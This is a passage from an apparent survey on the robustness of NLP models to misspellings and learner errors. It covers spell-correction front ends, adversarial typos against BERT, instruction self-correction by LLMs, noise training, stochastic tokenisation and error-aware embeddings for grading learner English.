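| German | 38.7 | 18.6 | 25.0 | 32% |
| Czech | 26.5 | 12.3 | 11.2 | −8% |

The spell-checker often had only one suggestion for French and German, but for Czech it often offered a long list of word forms. The first form on the list was a poor guess because choosing the right ending requires grammar as well as spelling.

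In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) placed a trained word recogniser in front of a classifier. The recogniser, a bidirectional LSTM, received each word's first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters between them, and predicted the intended word. This input is the same for "beuatiful" and "beautiful". The recogniser knew 10,000 words, so they tried three ways of handling other words: leaving the word as written, using a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary, or replacing the word with "a".

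One study tested BERT on film reviews, searching for the one- or two-letter changes that would mislead it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Repair | Clean | One letter changed | Two letters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Training on random typos | 90.2 | 41.0 | 15.8 |
| Training on harmful typos | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| Ordinary spell-checker | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
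| Recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Recogniser with second recogniser | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Recogniser, unknown words become "a" | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

Correction worked much better than training here. Replacing unknown words with "a" gave the best protection, even though it left 10.6% of words wrong after correction, compared with 6.9% with the second recogniser. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by the number of different outputs an attacker can produce. If every unrecognised spelling becomes "a", an attacker gains nothing by trying more of them.

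The accuracy of the recogniser should matter more for learners' text, because learners do not search for the spelling that does the most damage. Replacing words with "a" lowered BERT's accuracy on clean text from 89% to 84% in a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, because the recogniser altered correctly spelled names.

Whether to correct errors or train on them also depends on the task. Náplava and colleagues compared the two approaches using errors modelled on learner corpora. Grammar correction worked better for tasks with little training data, such as tagging and parsing. Training on errors worked better for translation, where the model was large and had plenty of data.

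### Letting a language model correct its own instructions

*Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent test in which Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large corrected an instruction before following it. A program searched for the most harmful changes to the instruction, either misspelling words (such as "clahsify") or replacing them (such as "emotion" for "sentiment"). The texts to classify stayed the same. The table shows the drop in accuracy as a percentage of accuracy with the original instruction.

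| Repair | Misspellings | Replacement words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 17.4 |
| Model corrects the instruction once | 1.6 | 13.0 |
| Model corrects it up to five times | 1.5 | 12.5 |
| Fine-tuned corrector, up to five times | 3.0 | 7.2 |
| Majority vote over several rewrites | 3.7 | 13.0 |
| Training to match the clean instruction's vectors | 5.3 | 11.3 |
| Replacing words to make the text more probable | 11.0 | 18.2 |

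A single correction removed about four-fifths of the loss from misspellings but only a quarter of the loss from replacement words. A replacement is a correctly spelled word, so there is less evidence of an error. The last method gave worse results than no repair, which shows that the most probable wording is not always what the writer intended.

One of the three tasks was to judge whether a sentence is grammatical. Correcting the instruction is safe in that task, but correcting the sentence would remove any errors the model has to detect.

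Correction also seems to help with programming requests, though the evidence is thin. *Noisy Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Code LLMs* (2026) describes a small model that adapts to faulty prompts while in use. When letters in the prompts were altered, the model solved 55.5% of the 164 HumanEval problems if it corrected the prompt first and 51.2% if it did not, a difference of only seven problems.

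### Does training on one kind of error help with another?

Belinkov and Bisk also trained translation models on text with different kinds of error. Their main model built each word's vector from its letters with a convolutional network, which applies small filters to runs of neighbouring letters. The table gives BLEU scores for German-to-English translation. "Scrambled" means a program shuffled all of a word's letters, and "keyboard" means it replaced one letter with one from a neighbouring key.

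| Training text | Clean | Scrambled | Keyboard | Real errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.8 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| Scrambled | 33.7 | 33.6 | 3.0 | 14.5 |
| Keyboard | 32.9 | 1.2 | 33.3 | 13.9 |
| Real errors | 25.8 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 34.6 |
| Scrambled and keyboard | 32.0 | 31.6 | 31.2 | 15.6 |
| All three | 31.3 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 31.6 |

Each model handled the kinds of errors it was trained on but few others. Training on scrambled words made the filters weight each position almost equally, so they largely ignored letter order. That helps with "nosie" for "noise", where the letters are only reordered, but not with "noide", where one letter is wrong.

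Neither kind of synthetic error helped much with real errors. In a sample of about 40 real German errors, 34% were phonetic misspellings, such as "Tud" for "Tut", and 32% left out a letter. The synthetic errors included neither type.

The score of 34.6 for training on real errors probably overstates how well this works. The German list covered only 1,344 words, with about 2.5 misspellings each, and supplied both the training and test errors, so the model could learn many of the test misspellings individually. The model also lost nine points on clean text.

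Synthetic errors can help more if they resemble real ones. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) reports that training on deleted, inserted, substituted and swapped letters recovered between 20% (Czech) and 50% (German) of the BLEU points lost to real misspellings. Scores on clean text changed by less than one point. Deleted letters may explain much of the difference from Belinkov and Bisk's result, since omissions were so common in their German sample. But the same training had no significant effect on scores for informal Reddit comments, where misspellings are only part of the difficulty.

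Newer models show a similar limit. Tao and colleagues conclude that noise training builds tolerance to errors at a particular scale, such as single letters. Yin and colleagues retrained BERT, and Marcuzzi and colleagues fine-tuned models to reduce bias, but each study used one program to make both its training and test errors, so neither shows whether the training transfers to other errors.

However, training on text with errors does not always reduce accuracy on clean text. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes fine-tuning a decision model with typing errors in half of the training items. In Portuguese, accuracy on text with typing errors rose from 93.0% to 94.6%, compared with 96.4% on clean text, so the training recovered about half of the accuracy lost to typing errors. In English, accuracy on text with typing errors rose by 0.8 points. Accuracy on clean text did not fall in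 either language.

The effect of fine-tuning language models on altered instructions varies when the prompts are clean. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) reports that two Llama models did best on a knowledge test with clean instructions after being fine-tuned only on altered ones. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model did best on a reasoning test after fine-tuning on clean instructions, even when a quarter of the test instructions were altered.

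### Training with varied token splits

A misspelling often breaks a word into unfamiliar tokens, so another approach is to train the model on unfamiliar splits. The spelling stays correct, but the tokenizer divides words differently each time. "Revolution" might be one token in one pass and "re", "v", "ol" and "ution" in another.

Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, compared several ways of choosing the splits. An existing method, StochasTok, repeatedly picks a token at random and divides it into two smaller tokens. For a text of m tokens, it makes this many splits:

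N = α × m

With α at 0.5, a 20-token question gets ten extra splits. StochasTok can't produce every possible segmentation. For example, it can't produce "re/vol/ution" if neither "revol" nor "volution" is a token, because it would have to produce one of them first. Steger and colleagues therefore developed a second method, Uniform-K, which gives every segmentation with the same total number of cuts an equal chance.

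They fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion parameters on 10,000 questions about the letters in words, such as which of four words ends in "o". The table gives its accuracy with normal splits and how much it changed when the test questions had random splits.

| Fine-tuning | α | Normal splits (%) | Change with random splits (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal splits | 0 | 94.0 | −29.8 |
| StochasTok | 0.1 | 94.8 | −11.7 |
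| StochasTok | 0.5 | 94.8 | −0.5 |
| Uniform-K | 0.1 | 93.8 | −4.8 |
| Uniform-K | 0.5 | 96.2 | −0.6 |

Varied splits removed nearly all the loss without reducing accuracy on normal text. When a program searched for the most harmful split, accuracy fell to 6.1% after normal fine-tuning but only to 69.6% after fine-tuning with Uniform-K.

These questions are about letters, so they are unusually sensitive to how a word is split, and they contain no misspellings. The only evidence on misspellings comes from a much smaller model, with 50 million parameters, that Steger and colleagues trained from scratch with StochasTok and tested on the questions by Altıntaş and colleagues. It was more accurate than a model trained on normal splits on keyboard errors (41% against 29%) and old spellings (50% against 35%), but less accurate on abbreviations (27% against 38%) and slightly less accurate overall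 (36.2% against 37.5%). Judging by the percentages, each of these three groups appears to have about 40 questions, so the gain on keyboard errors is about five questions. Varied splits are a promising repair for unusual tokens, but it is not yet known whether they help with learners' misspellings.

### When the error is the information

All of these repairs aim to make a system treat a faulty sentence as it would the correct one. That is the right goal for translation, but not for grading a learner's English. Let x be a learner's sentence, x′ its correction, f the encoder and g the grader, which takes the encoder's vector as input. If f(x) = f(x′), then g(f(x)) = g(f(x′)), so the grader must give both sentences the same mark, however well it was trained.

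A repair that helps one task can hurt another. Issam and colleagues fine-tuned translation models on errors and found that errors were harder to detect with a probe in the later layers. This probably helped the translations, but an error detector built on those layers would have less information about errors.

Farag, Rei and Briscoe (2017), in *An Error-Oriented Approach to Word Embedding Pre-Training*, did the opposite and trained word vectors to make errors stand out. They worked with FCE exam scripts, where the share of wrong words had a rank correlation of −0.63 with the score. Their method gives each run of n words a target:

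target = 1 / (1 + Σ e_i)

Here e_i is 1 if an annotator marked word i as part of an error and 0 otherwise. One learner wrote "The problems started in the box office", using "in" instead of "at". The three words "started in the" contain one error, so their target is 0.5. A run of words with no errors has a target of 1, and a run with two wrong words has a target of 0.33.

The model joins the vectors of the n words into one long vector v and predicts the target as σ(W · v), where W is a set of trained weights. Training adjusts both W and the word vectors to reduce the squared difference between prediction and target. A second version also trains on the corrected scripts, where every target is 1.

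Farag and colleagues used the resulting vectors to initialize a convolutional network that predicts a script's score from 1 to 40. They compared these with GloVe vectors, word2vec vectors trained on Google News, and vectors from an earlier method that learns from essay scores and random wrong words. The table shows the correlation (Pearson's r) between predicted and actual scores on 97 test scripts.

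| Starting vectors | 1,061 training scripts | 8,842 training scripts |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.475 | 0.568 |
| word2vec | 0.488 | 0.626 |
| Essay scores and random wrong words | 0.494 | 0.624 |
| Learners' errors | 0.521 | 0.667 |
| Learners' errors and corrections | 0.538 | 0.674 |

Both error-trained versions started from the same GloVe vectors as the first row, so the gain came from the additional training. Training on learners' own errors also helped more than training on random ones. When Farag and colleagues used the models to find runs of words containing errors, the model trained on random wrong words did no better than chance. With the smaller training set, its average precision was 0.25, compared with 0.26 for random guessing and 0.47 for the model trained on learners' errors.

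The test set is small, and an older system with many hand-designed features still predicted the scores better. The approach also needs scripts in which people have marked the errors.

Unlike language grading, content grading should give "streched" and "stretched" the same credit, so an encoder that gives them the same vector makes content grading fairer. When an exam is marked for both content and language, the language mark should therefore be based on the original text and, if correction proves reliable, the content mark on a corrected copy.

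Some departures from the standard are not errors. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* notes that normalising a novel can remove a character's dialect, which a translator may want to preserve. It also points out that "labor" and "labour" are both standard, so a system should handle either without converting one to the other.

### What a developer should measure

The first thing to consider is accuracy on clean text, because a repair may help writers who make many errors but hurt those who make few. Belinkov and Bisk's German model became more tolerant of real errors but lost nine points on clean text.

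The developer also needs the system's accuracy on real learner text, with and without the repair, and on the same text after people have corrected it. These scores give R, the share of the lost accuracy that the repair recovers. The learner text should come from a different source than any errors used in training. If the system acts only when its confidence is above some threshold, the developer should set that threshold on learner text too. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* found that typing errors alone made a threshold set on clean text unreliable.

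If the repair is a corrector, people should check how often it changes the meaning. Standard scores for grammar correction do not measure this, because they penalise any change that differs from the annotators' version. *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026), which relied partly on a language model as judge, rated about 74% of such changes as at least as good as the annotators' own. Reviewers who check for changes in meaning should see the question or task as well as the sentence, since otherwise they might accept "impaired" for "impared". Their sample should include sentences that were already correct, where changing the meaning can only do harm.
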